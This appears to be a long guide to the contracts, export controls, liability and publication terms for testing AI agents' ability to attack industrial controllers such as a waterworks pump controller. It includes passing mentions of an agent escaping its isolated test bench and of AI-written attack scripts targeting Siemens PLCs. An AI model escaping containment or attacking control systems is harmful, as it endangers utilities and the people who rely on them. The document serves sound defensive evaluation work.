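A written authorisation should list the systems, dates and permitted actions, and someone with authority over those systems has to sign it. In 2019 a sheriff in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse, although the state's judicial branch had hired them. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. A waterworks could make a similar mistake by authorising a test that includes its integrator's maintenance server. It can permit an attack on its own pump controller but not on that server, even if the two are connected.

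The scope in the contract, the instructions to the agent and the network's technical limits should all match. Anthropic advises testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as claims about the test environment. Every partner should be able to stop a run immediately without paying a penalty. If a test involves moving machinery, a person needs a stop switch that works whatever the agent is doing.

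An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses, including claims by outsiders. It makes sense for whoever controls the isolation to indemnify the others if an agent gets out, while the vendor remains responsible for defects in its product. But an indemnity only helps if the party giving it can pay, and some evaluators can't give one. US federal agencies generally may not sign open-ended indemnities, and UK government bodies may need the Treasury's approval. An indemnity also can't transfer criminal guilt, and in many places it can't cover a regulator's fine.

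Insurance can cover losses from a test, but the parties need to check what the policy excludes. Cyber insurance often excludes physical damage, property insurance often excludes damage from a cyber attack, and some insurers now exclude losses caused by AI. All three exclusions could apply if a tower overflows during an AI test. The evaluator should describe the test to the insurer and get written confirmation of cover before the first run.

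### Setting the liability cap

A liability cap is the most that one party has to pay another under the contract, and it doesn't limit what an outsider can claim. A common mistake is to base the cap on the expected loss.

Suppose an evaluator plans 60 independent runs, each with a 5 per cent chance of ruining a $4,000 controller, and replaces each ruined unit. With these invented figures, the test will ruin three controllers on average, for an expected loss of 60 × 0.05 × $4,000 = $12,000. There is about a 35 per cent chance of losing more than three controllers, in which case a $12,000 cap would be too low.

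The runs may not be independent, either. If the AI model finds a reliable way to disable the controller, it could do so in all 60 runs, for a loss of 60 × $4,000 = $240,000. A lender who wants full protection needs either a cap of that size or a rule that the test stops after a set number of losses. If the evaluator has to stop after five, the cap can fall to $20,000.

A rare accident matters far more. Suppose each run also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 million accident, such as an injury or an attack on another utility. Over 60 runs, the chance is about 0.6 per cent, which adds only $30,000 to the expected loss. But if the parties set the cap at the new expected loss of $42,000 and the accident happens, an asset owner facing the $5 million claim could recover less than 1 per cent of it from the evaluator. The cap for accidents should therefore be about $5 million, with insurance to match.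 The parties can still use the expected loss to judge whether the premium is reasonable.

An evaluator that can't afford that insurance can limit the worst damage a test could cause. It could buy the controllers itself, keep the test bench off the internet and simulate the machinery, so that an agent can't move dangerous equipment or reach other people's systems.

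## Export rules on equipment, know-how and findings

A test often involves people and computers in several countries, and export law then imposes conditions that the partners can't waive by contract. Four things can cross a border: the controller, the engineering software, technical information such as a plant configuration, and the findings, including any attack code the AI model writes. An export licence is a government's permission to send something to a particular place or person, and is separate from the vendor's software licence.

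Many of the relevant controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on lists of military items and "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. Each state applies the lists through its own law. In the EU, the dual-use regulation makes the Wassenaar standards directly applicable in every member state (SIPRI, 2026). The EU's latest list, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), was published in November 2025 and follows the Wassenaar list of December 2024 (*Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025). An item that is not on the list usually needs no licence, unless sanctions cover the destination or the sender knows of a prohibited use, such as a weapons programme.

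### Controllers, software and plant data

The pump-control function of an ordinary controller seldom puts it on the export control lists. Some motor drives are listed because they run at 600 hertz or more and could power uranium centrifuges, but a waterworks pump normally runs near 50 or 60. Encryption is a likelier reason for needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use controls, looks for encryption that keeps data confidential and doesn't count functions such as authentication and digital signatures. A controller that only checks the signature on its firmware therefore isn't controlled for encryption, while one that encrypts its network traffic may need a licence or an exception.

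Engineering software also has to be classified for export control, and letting someone in another country download it is an export, just like posting them a disc. The evaluator rarely has to classify a product itself, because a vendor that sells abroad should already have done so. Lending equipment across a border also counts as an export. US rules continue to apply to a US-made controller after it leaves the country, so a British laboratory that sends one on to Germany has to check both UK and US law.

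Export controls cover less technical information than many owners expect. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* defines controlled technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled goods. Information common to controlled and uncontrolled goods is not controlled. The small-town waterworks has good reason to keep its set points and pump program confidential, but they are probably not controlled. A chemical plant's records need closer checking because some corrosion-resistant pumps and valves are export-controlled for their possible use in making chemical weapons.

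### Attack code and reports of flaws

In 2013 the Wassenaar states added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covers software designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat protective measures on a device, and then to extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The states listed the tools that generate, command or deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the controls implicitly affected flaws and exploits, which no export rule had covered before. An early critic writing for Just Security doubted that anyone could separate the code that installs intrusion software from the intrusion software itself.

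AI tests make that distinction harder because the same agent may write an exploit, deliver it and explain how it works. On a plain reading, the outputs of a waterworks test would divide as follows.

| Output | Probable position |
|---|---|
| A script that logs in with a default password and starts the pump | Not intrusion software, unless it also hides from monitoring |
| An exploit that runs an attacker's code on the controller | Not listed itself, but instructions for developing it may be controlled technology |
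| A program built to generate or deliver such exploits | Probably listed |
| A general-purpose AI model that can write exploits | Probably outside this entry, since nobody designed it specially for that |
| An explanation of the flaw, sent to the vendor for repair | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |

The states added the exemption for vulnerability disclosure in 2017, along with one for responding to cyber incidents. Disclosure means communicating with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix, which includes sending a report to the controller's maker but not to a competitor. The exemption covers technology but not tools. An evaluator can explain an exploit to the vendor without a licence, but may need one to send the program that generated it.

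The United States adopted these controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) and finished the details in 2022. The same rule created License Exception ACE, which lets exporters send these cybersecurity items to most destinations without applying for a licence. Its limits appear in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the online version of US federal regulations:

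- ACE does not cover embargoed destinations such as Iran and North Korea.
- It generally excludes government users in a wider group of countries, which includes China but also Israel and Taiwan.
- In China, Russia and some other countries it also excludes most private users, though not for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

The second limit can apply to utilities, because ACE treats a utility as a government user if a government owns at least 25 per cent of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. A publicly owned waterworks in Britain is unaffected because Britain is outside the restricted group, but a US evaluator would probably need a licence to send an attack tool to a state-owned one in Israel. The restrictions on government users apply even when the purpose is to disclose a flaw, but the evaluator can still send them an explanation of it, because US rules exempt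 that information from control altogether.

Export controls generally stop applying to technical information once it is published, but UK and US rules differ on drafts. Under the UK guidance, a researcher needs a licence to send controlled technology to an overseas peer reviewer, even if they intend to publish it. US rules treat a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers as already published, provided the researcher intends to make it public if a journal accepts it.

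### When a colleague's nationality matters

Under US law, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule covers reading source code and being told how something works, but not running a finished program. It does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen, a permanent resident or, in some cases, a refugee. A similar rule applies abroad, so a London laboratory holding US-controlled source code may need US permission before showing it to a colleague from a third country.

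UK export controls depend on where people are, not their nationality, except for some activities of UK persons overseas. A Chinese researcher in London can read UK-controlled technology without an export licence, but a British researcher who opens the same file in Delhi has exported it to India. The EU regulation also covers what leaves EU territory.

ACE permits deemed exports of the cybersecurity items to most foreign nationals, including Chinese nationals who don't act for a government, but not to nationals of the embargoed countries.

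Buchalter (2026), a US law firm, advises employers to classify their technology before considering citizenship. An evaluator who does this can skip citizenship checks for files that aren't controlled.

### Sending controlled data to a hosted model

US rules exempt some encrypted transfers from the definition of an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the data to remain encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may receive the means of decrypting it. The exemption suits a backup that a cloud company stores but can't decrypt, but not a prompt to a hosted model, because the model has to work on readable text. If the AI developer is the intended recipient, the data still reaches a recipient abroad, even though it was encrypted in transit. If the developer is a third party, it has the means of decryption, so the exemption doesn't apply.

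The British approach is more favourable. The UK government looks at where the intended recipient is, whether or not the data is encrypted. In one of its examples, a company needs no licence to store controlled gun designs on a foreign server that only its UK staff can open. A British evaluator could argue that sending a prompt to a model in the United States is similar, since only people in Britain read the prompt and the reply. The argument is reasonable but untested, and the guidance, which dates from March 2021, doesn't mention AI models.

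It does not hold if people at the developer read the file. The guidance requires a licence if a provider's overseas staff will intentionally have access, and before penetration testing if an overseas organisation is likely to review controlled technology. A developer that joins the test as a partner and wants the transcripts is clearly a recipient. Misuse monitoring is a harder case, because the evaluator doesn't want anyone to read the prompts but can expect an attack test to trigger a review. The safest course is to agree on who may review the transcripts and obtain a licence covering them, or to remove the controlled parts.

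A model's reply may also be an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that information can be controlled whether a person or a model produced it, and that the developer, which decides who gets access, is the most likely exporter. It also argues that a reply to one user isn't a publication, even if anyone can use the model. The article found no authoritative US guidance on outputs. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four US developers, and all produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers, and the work didn't concern industrial controllers.

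### When the government restricts the model

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, reports that a letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A second letter on 26 June let selected partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence.

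The letter's legal basis is doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries but restricted foreigners from everywhere. A customer has sued to overturn the letter. Anthropic later said that the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, but later that month National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* still described Mythos as limited to approved US institutions.

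Governments can also restrict a test informally. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 for testing before its September release, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not confirm why. Washington had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute but reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, the UK's AI minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An evaluator outside the United States should therefore plan for losing access to the model partway through a test, perhaps by preparing to test an open-weight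 model as well.

A November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips restricts data centres that rent advanced chips to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It is not aimed at a British university that rents chips to run an open-weight model. The rule also abolished a US control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of advanced closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had stopped enforcing that control in 2025.

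### Nuclear plants

Tests involving a nuclear plant face stricter rules. In the United States, the Department of Energy controls nuclear know-how under its Part 810 regulations. These cover technology for equipment that controls the power level in a reactor core or the flow of its primary coolant, so a configuration file for that equipment can be covered even if the controller is an ordinary product. They also cover sharing the technology with foreign nationals inside the country. A general authorisation permits much civil work with countries such as Britain and Germany, though the work must usually be reported. Other destinations require specific approval from the Secretary of Energy, which can take many months.

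British controls are also wider for nuclear technology. They cover all technology directly associated with listed nuclear goods, without the usual requirement that the information be specific to the controlled feature. An evaluator that mainly wants to study pumps and valves can avoid most of these controls by choosing a water or gas plant.

### A test across four countries

Suppose a London evaluator tests a US-hosted model on a copy of a British waterworks. The pump controller is American, and the motor drive comes from a German vendor, which lends an engineer. The team includes a Chinese national in London and a British researcher spending a month in India.

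1. The evaluator buys the controller and software from the United States and asks for their US classifications. Ordinary models probably need no individual licence for Britain. It keeps the classifications in case it later sends the controller elsewhere.
2. The waterworks sends its configuration to London. This isn't an export, because the file stays in the UK.
3. The German engineer sends the drive's technical documents. If they are controlled, this is an export from the EU, but the EU has a general authorisation that covers most listed items going to Britain.
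4. The engineer joins a video call from Munich. Showing the waterworks file on screen is a transfer to Germany, and it needs a licence only if the file contains controlled technology. If the engineer comes to London, the screen is no longer an issue, but taking the file home on a laptop is.
5. The Chinese colleague may read the file under UK law. The evaluator checks US law only for US-controlled technology or source code. The researcher in India needs cover under a UK licence to open anything controlled from there.
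6. The evaluator sends the file to the model. An ordinary waterworks file needs no licence, whoever reads it. If the file were controlled, the evaluator would have to settle whether the developer's staff are recipients.
7. The model finds a flaw and writes an exploit for the American controller. ACE would normally cover any controlled technology coming back to Britain. The evaluator explains the flaw to the American vendor under the disclosure exemption. It withholds the method from the German vendor, unless the drive has the same flaw or a licence covers the transfer.

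With a typical waterworks and typical equipment, only the last step is likely to involve controlled information.

### Prohibitions, paperwork and caution

There are few outright prohibitions. Sanctions bar exports to some countries, companies and people. ACE also doesn't cover an export if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's permission. Written authorisation for the test bench resolves this for use on the bench, but not for a partner who plans to use the attack tool elsewhere.

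Most other requirements are paperwork that can delay a test. Exporters must submit a classification request before shipping some encryption products that can attack networks. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC*, they can then ship immediately to a list of mostly allied countries but must wait 30 days for others. In Britain, an evaluator using an open licence must keep records and accept audits. Individual UK licences usually last two years, so a long project may need a renewal. Anyone unsure about a US item can ask the Bureau for a classification or an advisory opinion, though a favourable opinion doesn't guarantee a licence.

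Organisations also add restrictions that no export rule requires, such as keeping all foreigners off a project or treating every confidential file as controlled. Such restrictions can be unlawful. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizen workers. If a vendor declines to lend a controller "for export reasons", the evaluator should ask for the item's classification, the destination and the rule that applies. A vendor with a real obstacle can usually provide all three, and the evaluator can then apply for a licence or choose another controller model.

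## Reputation and the terms for publishing results

A vendor or asset owner with no legal reason to refuse a test may still refuse because of what the evaluator will publish. Suppose an evaluator reports that an AI model overfilled the small-town waterworks' tower in 7 of 20 attempts, and names the pump controller. The vendor's other customers will ask whether their plants are safe, and a competitor's sales staff can show them the report. A regulator may ask the waterworks why the model could reach the controller at all. An attacker learns which controller is worth attacking. A headline is unlikely to mention that the model may have succeeded only because the evaluator chose a weak password.

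No vendor is known to have turned down an AI evaluator out of concern for its reputation. The evidence that vendors have this concern is older and mostly indirect. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Idaho lab concentrates on cyber-security* (2011) said that companies left many cyber attacks unreported because they feared the financial and public relations consequences. Three disputes from the same period show what vendors had to fear from testing itself.

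### Siemens and the Idaho laboratory

In 2008 Siemens asked the US Department of Homeland Security to look for weaknesses in PCS 7, its control system for process plants, with Idaho National Laboratory doing the testing. Siemens wanted to check and improve its security design, learn from the laboratory's attackers and help customers meet new rules for chemical plants, according to *Control System Security Assessments* (Edwards and Stauffer, 2008), a joint presentation by the laboratory and Siemens to the company's customers. Siemens planned to ship a test system from Germany in May. The laboratory would attack it from July to mid-September and deliver a report in November, and Siemens would report on its follow-up by May 2009.

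Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in June 2010, had used Siemens controllers to spin Iranian uranium centrifuges at unsafe speeds while operators saw normal readings. In January 2011 the New York Times connected it to the Idaho work. According to *NY Times*, Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the story, DHS had briefed US officials on the laboratory's findings, and the story implied that Stuxnet's developers had used the briefing. Mikko (2011), in *New Info on Stuxnet*, a post for the security firm F-Secure, objected that the newspaper had no direct proof that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet. He added that Siemens had apparently believed the testing was for protecting industrial systems. But he also reproduced a slide to confirm that the joint testing had happened. It came from the 2008 presentation, which Siemens had given to show customers that it took security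 seriously.

In April 2011 an Iranian general, Gholam Reza Jalali, accused Siemens of giving Iran's enemies information about its software, and called for complaints in international courts. Siemens did not answer Computerworld's questions and declined to comment to Reuters, whose report Stabroek News published as *Iran accuses Siemens over Stuxnet virus attack* (2011). Marty Edwards, one of the two presenters, replied for the laboratory. He told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had used research done there to create Stuxnet, and that the laboratory had identified design flaws the industry had known about for years.

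In Control Global's *Are National Lab security assessments complete?* (2011), control systems specialist Joe Weiss reported an informal explanation from Alan Cone of Siemens, who said the company had wanted to know its systems' vulnerabilities. Weiss complained that the vendor and the laboratory usually negotiated the scope of such tests under a non-disclosure agreement, so users could not tell what the testers had left out. He suspected that the laboratory had missed serious flaws in Siemens controllers, or had found them and not disclosed them. He also listed three "critical vulnerabilities" from the 2008 slides, although the slides present these as goals for the attackers, not as findings. Without a published report, his readers could not easily notice the mistake.

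There is no public proof of whether the Idaho results reached Stuxnet's developers. Publishing the scope and a summary of the results would probably not have stopped the Iranian accusation, but it would have answered much of Weiss's criticism. A vendor that works with a government evaluator today could reasonably ask for a list of every agency that will receive the findings.

### A withdrawn talk

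In May 2011 Dillon Beresford, a researcher at the testing firm NSS Labs, was due to demonstrate attacks on industrial control systems at a conference in Dallas. He withdrew at the last minute after discussions with Siemens and the DHS response team for industrial systems, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011). DHS said it did not encourage anyone to release sensitive details before a solution was available. Beresford cited the safety of people who relied on the equipment and said DHS had not tried to censor him. In *SCADA Security Vulnerability* (2011), the industrial security consultancy Digital Bond found it hard to believe that he had only just understood how serious his findings were.

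Three weeks later, Digital Bond (2011) argued that the intervention had backfired by turning a small or moderate story into a widely publicized controversy. Siemens played down the findings as the product of "special laboratory conditions". In *New Siemens SCADA Vulnerabilities Kept Secret*, Schneier placed this response in a long history of companies dismissing flaws until somebody published them. Beresford presented his work at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that August, about eleven weeks after the cancelled talk.

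The delay was useful. Tofino Security's *Siemens Cyber Security Report Card (Part 1 of 2) (plus Presentation)* records that Siemens had patches for its S7-1200 controllers by the time of a customer conference that year. It also criticises Siemens for not telling those customers about other flaws it already knew of, which became public shortly afterwards. Siemens and Beresford could have had the same delay with less publicity by agreeing on a date well before the conference.

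### Project Basecamp

In January 2012, Digital Bond's Project Basecamp team presented its results at Digital Bond's own conference without first telling the vendors or the government, according to CISA's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*. The team's six researchers, including Beresford and two who stayed anonymous, had attacked controllers from several makers. Digital Bond's *PLC Security* named seven devices, one of which the team had ruined early on. CISA's list of affected vendors included General Electric (GE), Rockwell, Schneider, Koyo and Schweitzer.

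Digital Bond also published working attacks. Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced the first, an add-on for the widely used attack toolkit Metasploit that targeted a GE controller. Wightman (2012), the project's leader, released more for Valentine's Day. In April Digital Bond (2012) added three, including one that could load a rogue program onto a Schneider controller, much as Stuxnet had done to Siemens equipment.

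Digital Bond's founder, Dale Peterson, told SecurityWeek that such attacks had been difficult to demonstrate to a plant manager. He hoped customers with working tools would push vendors to add basic security after decades of neglect. DHS thought the project would do more harm than good. Tenable (2012) gave defenders some help on the first day by releasing add-ons for its scanning products that could detect the insecure controllers. But no patches existed yet for owners to install, and anyone could download the attacks.

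Peterson's argument is weaker for an AI capability test. Publishing the AI's success rate against a named controller already gives customers a reason to press the vendor, so the evaluator has little need to publish the attack code too.

### Why a vendor might take part anyway

Refusing to cooperate doesn't keep a vendor's products out of the news. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), as NSA (2026) announced. They named five families of Siemens controllers, including the safety versions of the S7-1500, as targets of the AI-written scripts. Help Net Security reported that earlier warnings in 2026 had named Rockwell and Schneider. Researchers can also name products they have bought, as Zhou and colleagues did.

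A vendor that takes part can correct mistakes before publication and have a fix or advice ready when the results come out. Careful wording can also help the vendor, as it did in the August advisory, where the agencies said at the start that attackers were targeting other makes too and directed owners to Siemens for patches and support. An evaluator could give similar context, for example by saying that the attack relied on a default password and would probably work on other makes.

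This case for taking part is strongest for large vendors, whose products somebody will eventually test. It is weaker for a small vendor with an obscure controller, which might avoid attention for years by refusing. It is weakest for an asset owner, because nobody can lawfully test its plant and publish the result without its permission. An evaluator should therefore be much more willing to grant anonymity to a waterworks than to the maker of its controller.

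### What the partner can ask for

The least restrictive term is advance notice. The partner receives the report perhaps two weeks before publication so that it can brief its customers, but it has no right to change anything. Readers get the results only two weeks later. A notice period of several months would make the results less useful to them, since a newer AI model may have replaced the tested one by then.

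Giving the vendor a right to correct factual errors usually makes the report better. A vendor's engineer may notice that the evaluator has the wrong firmware version or has misread a status light. But the vendor may also treat its own interpretation as a fact. For example, Siemens might have asked Beresford to add that he worked under special laboratory conditions. If the evaluator makes the final decision and prints the vendor's disagreement beside the result, readers lose very little.

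Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed protects plants that use the controller, but it also keeps their owners from taking precautions such as disconnecting it from the internet. The delay needs an end date because some flaws are never fixed. Weiss wrote in September 2011 that one flaw in Siemens controllers was as old as the product line and still unfixed, although a researcher had demonstrated it at a conference in 2009. Waiting to publish after a patch comes out is also risky. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* links to a finding by Forescout that attackers exploited a flaw in an internet-connected device after the patch but before public disclosure.

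Readers lose much more when a report anonymises the product. An owner can't tell from a report on "a widely used controller" whether its own plant is at risk, and the description casts suspicion on every maker. Other laboratories can't repeat the test either, because controllers of the same class differ in their protocols, memory layout and protections. Forescout had to adapt its attack even to move it from one WAGO model to another.

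| What the report names | What another laboratory can do |
|---|---|
| "A programmable logic controller" | Test some other device, without knowing whether a different result contradicts the first |
| The maker and the flaw's catalogue number | Look up the affected products and guess which one the evaluator used |
| The maker and model | Buy the device, perhaps with firmware that behaves differently |
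| The maker, model, firmware version and settings | Repeat the test |

Anonymity may not protect the vendor either. If the report mentions the S7comm protocol or network port 102, any specialist will recognise Siemens equipment. If a vendor insists on temporary anonymity, the evaluator can give the full details in confidence to an independent laboratory so that it can repeat the test. The evaluator can then publish the vendor's name on an agreed date.

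A publication veto lets the partner block the entire report, so readers may never learn that anyone ran the test. If partners block mainly the embarrassing results, the published record becomes biased. Even a partial release can tell readers very little. The public summary of Idaho National Laboratory's *Siemens-INL SCADA System Assessments*, which covers two Siemens systems, states that testers found vulnerabilities and reported them to Siemens, but it doesn't say what the vulnerabilities were or how serious they were.

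Some contracts effectively let the vendor or asset owner veto publication. A review period with no deadline does this, and so does a definition of confidential information that includes "test results". An evaluator should check a draft contract for both.

### When a model finds many flaws at once

In coordinated disclosure, the evaluator reports a flaw privately to the vendor, which reproduces it, writes a fix and tests it. The two then publish an advisory along with the fix. The process is harder if an AI model produces dozens of reports in a week, because an engineer has to spend time checking each one, whether or not it is correct.

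Suppose the transcripts from the waterworks test contain 40 apparent flaws in the pump controller (all figures here are invented). The evaluator's engineers try each one on a clean controller and merge those with the same cause, which leaves 12. The evaluator then sends all 12 to the vendor, ranked by the harm an attacker could do. If the vendor can fix three a month, it will have fixed nine after 90 days. Publishing everything at that point would reveal three unfixed flaws, so the parties could agree on 90 days for the nine most dangerous and 120 for the rest. Small batches of reports would be easier for the vendor to handle, but it would not yet know about the flaws in later batches, which an attacker with a similar model might find.

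One flaw may also affect several companies. The flaw in Forescout's test was in Nucleus, software that Siemens owns and other manufacturers build into their devices. A coordinator such as CISA can help an evaluator reach all the affected companies.

Published repair times are only a rough guide for controllers. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021. Controller makers probably need longer because they have to test each fix on many hardware versions. CISA may publish after 45 days if a vendor doesn't respond. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. That figure came early and mostly concerned ordinary software, so it is better evidence of a backlog than of repair times. An evaluator can ask the vendor for its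 median and longest repair times over the past two years and set the deadline from those.

Plants also need time after the fix comes out. The August advisory tells owners to test every update in a development environment before installing it, which could take months at a waterworks with one engineer. Waiting for every plant to install the fix would postpone publication indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to announce the flaw when the patch is released and withhold the attack details for another month.

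None of this has to delay the main result of a capability test. The evaluator can publish, for example, that the model succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts without revealing how. If the number alone would direct attackers to an unfixed flaw, the evaluator can leave out the controller's name until the deadline.

### Wording for a clause

The following clause gives a vendor notice, corrections and a limited delay, but no veto. The periods are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer should adapt the text to the governing law.

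1. The Evaluator will send the Partner the full draft report 30 days before publication. The Partner may comment within 20 days. If it does not, the Evaluator may publish.
2. The Evaluator will correct factual errors. If the parties disagree about a fact, the Evaluator will decide and will print the Partner's statement of up to 300 words with the report.
3. The Evaluator will remove the Partner's trade secrets and any plant configuration. Test methods, numbers of attempts and results are not confidential information.
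4. The Evaluator will report each confirmed flaw to the manufacturer within five working days. It will withhold the details needed to exploit the flaw until 30 days after a fix is available or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first. The parties may extend the 90 days once, by up to 45 days, for a named flaw.
5. The report will name the manufacturer, model and firmware version. The Evaluator may withhold these names while a period under paragraph 4 is running, and will publish them when it ends. The Evaluator will not name an asset owner or its plant without written consent.
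6. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, either party may warn the public at once. Nothing in this clause limits a legal duty to report.
7. The Evaluator will give the Partner a list of everyone who receives unpublished findings, including government agencies.
8. The report will describe what the Partner supplied, reproduce this clause and summarise the changes that the Partner requested.
9. The Partner has no other right to prevent, delay or change publication, and may not recall equipment or end the agreement because of a result.

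## Forms of partnership with vendors and utilities

There is no public record of a vendor accepting terms like these for an AI capability test. But vendors and utilities have let outsiders attack their equipment for about twenty years. Those arrangements show who can supply the equipment, who pays, who sees the raw results and what the public gets to read. In 2026 the AI developers' access programmes brought several of the same companies together for defensive work. So far those programmes have produced fixes but no measurement of what a model could do to a plant.

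### Lending equipment to a national laboratory

The US Department of Energy has a standing arrangement for such partnerships, called Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS). It started as an idea in 2018, ran pilot tests in 2020 and began regular work in 2021. According to the department's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems*, manufacturers and asset owners sign a standard agreement and supply the equipment. The agreement sets the scope of testing and the process for disclosing flaws, so new vendors don't have to negotiate these from scratch.

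Schneider Electric was the first manufacturer to sign, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE CESER Partners with Schneider Electric to Strengthen Energy Sector Cybersecurity*. Idaho National Laboratory counts Rockwell, which joined in February 2024, as the sixth industry partner. Participation is voluntary, and a vendor can start with only some of its products. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes power grid equipment, first submitted its protective relays, which monitor voltage, and hoped to add controllers later, according to CyberScoop's *Electric equipment vendor Schweitzer joins US testing program to defend grid*. Its chief executive, David Whitehead, expected the programme to warn other vendors of flaws more quickly.

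Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)* describes a programme in which six national laboratories take part. Control engineers set up the equipment, then security researchers take it apart, list its hardware and software components and look for flaws. The vendor gets a report it can act on, and the component lists go into a central repository that the laboratories use to find weak parts shared by many products. Asset owners can tell the programme which equipment matters to them and how they configure it. In return, they get advice on protecting a device until its vendor releases a patch, according to *Energy Cyber Sense*, a 2026 slide deck hosted by NASEO, the association of US state energy officials.

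The public sees much less. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-35535* (2021), for example, is a catalogue entry for a flaw in Hitachi Energy's grid equipment, and includes the company's thanks to a named CyTRICS researcher. In November 2022, GE published a set of flaws, including one rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Some vendors took part without any public announcement, at least in the programme's early years. Owners can learn what to patch from the published entries, but the entries don't show how many products the laboratories attacked without success.

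An AI evaluator could reuse most of the CyTRICS agreement, which already covers equipment loans, scope and disclosure. The evaluator would have to add terms on the AI model's access to the equipment and on scoring, as well as a right to publish success rates.

### Tests that asset owners organise

In oil and gas, asset owners choose what to test and vendors join afterwards. The owners work through a consortium called LOGIIC (Linking the Oil and Gas Industry to Improve Cybersecurity), whose members have included BP, Chevron and Total. According to ISA, the automation engineers' society, members contribute money and expertise, and their staff meet regularly to choose projects. The US Department of Homeland Security pays SRI International, a research organisation, to lead the technical work. ISASecure's *Automation Federation releases report commissioned by LOGIIC* credits vendors with volunteering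 time, equipment and test environments.

Vendors probably volunteer because the members are their customers. A controller maker can ignore a request from a university more easily than one from several oil companies that will each buy control systems for the next thirty years. The contracts also help, because a host organisation, the Automation Federation, signs an agreement with every member and every other participant, so a vendor doesn't have to sign separately with each oil company.

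Fourteen organisations took part in LOGIIC's first project, which built a test bed at Sandia National Laboratories with two working models of control systems, one for a refinery and one for a pipeline (Sandia National Laboratories' *LOGIIC helps keep oil, gas control systems safe*). Industry members gave or lent most of the hardware and software. One Sandia researcher had the job of coordinating the vendors to get it delivered, installed and configured, according to Sandia Lab News. Evaluators who expect free equipment should still budget for this work.

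Later projects examined safety systems, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. Industrial Cyber's *LOGIIC program completes Project 12 testing to review and study cybersecurity issues* reports that Project 11 covered several vendors' safety controllers, engineering workstations and operator screens, and that Project 12 covered the instruments connected to them. The Project 12 report, as quoted in ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*, found a "pervasive industry-wide security problem". This is a strong finding for people who write standards, but an owner can't use it to decide which instrument to replace first.

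*Dragos Collaborates with LOGIIC to Improve Awareness Around Sensor Level Cybersecurity*, by Wightman, Vajda and Cowell, explains that the testers deliver their full results to the consortium, which later summarises them for the public. This arrangement is much slower than that of Project Basecamp, which Wightman had led and which released working attacks before the vendors had heard about them.

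A single customer has less influence. Southern Company, a large US utility, asked 17 vendors for lists of the components in 38 devices at one substation, and 60 per cent couldn't provide them. Getting the rest took 60 days and dozens of meetings, and several lists were out of date, according to NASEO's slides. A small water utility would probably do worse with the same vendors, so an evaluator working with one should look for a trade association or a larger utility to join the request.

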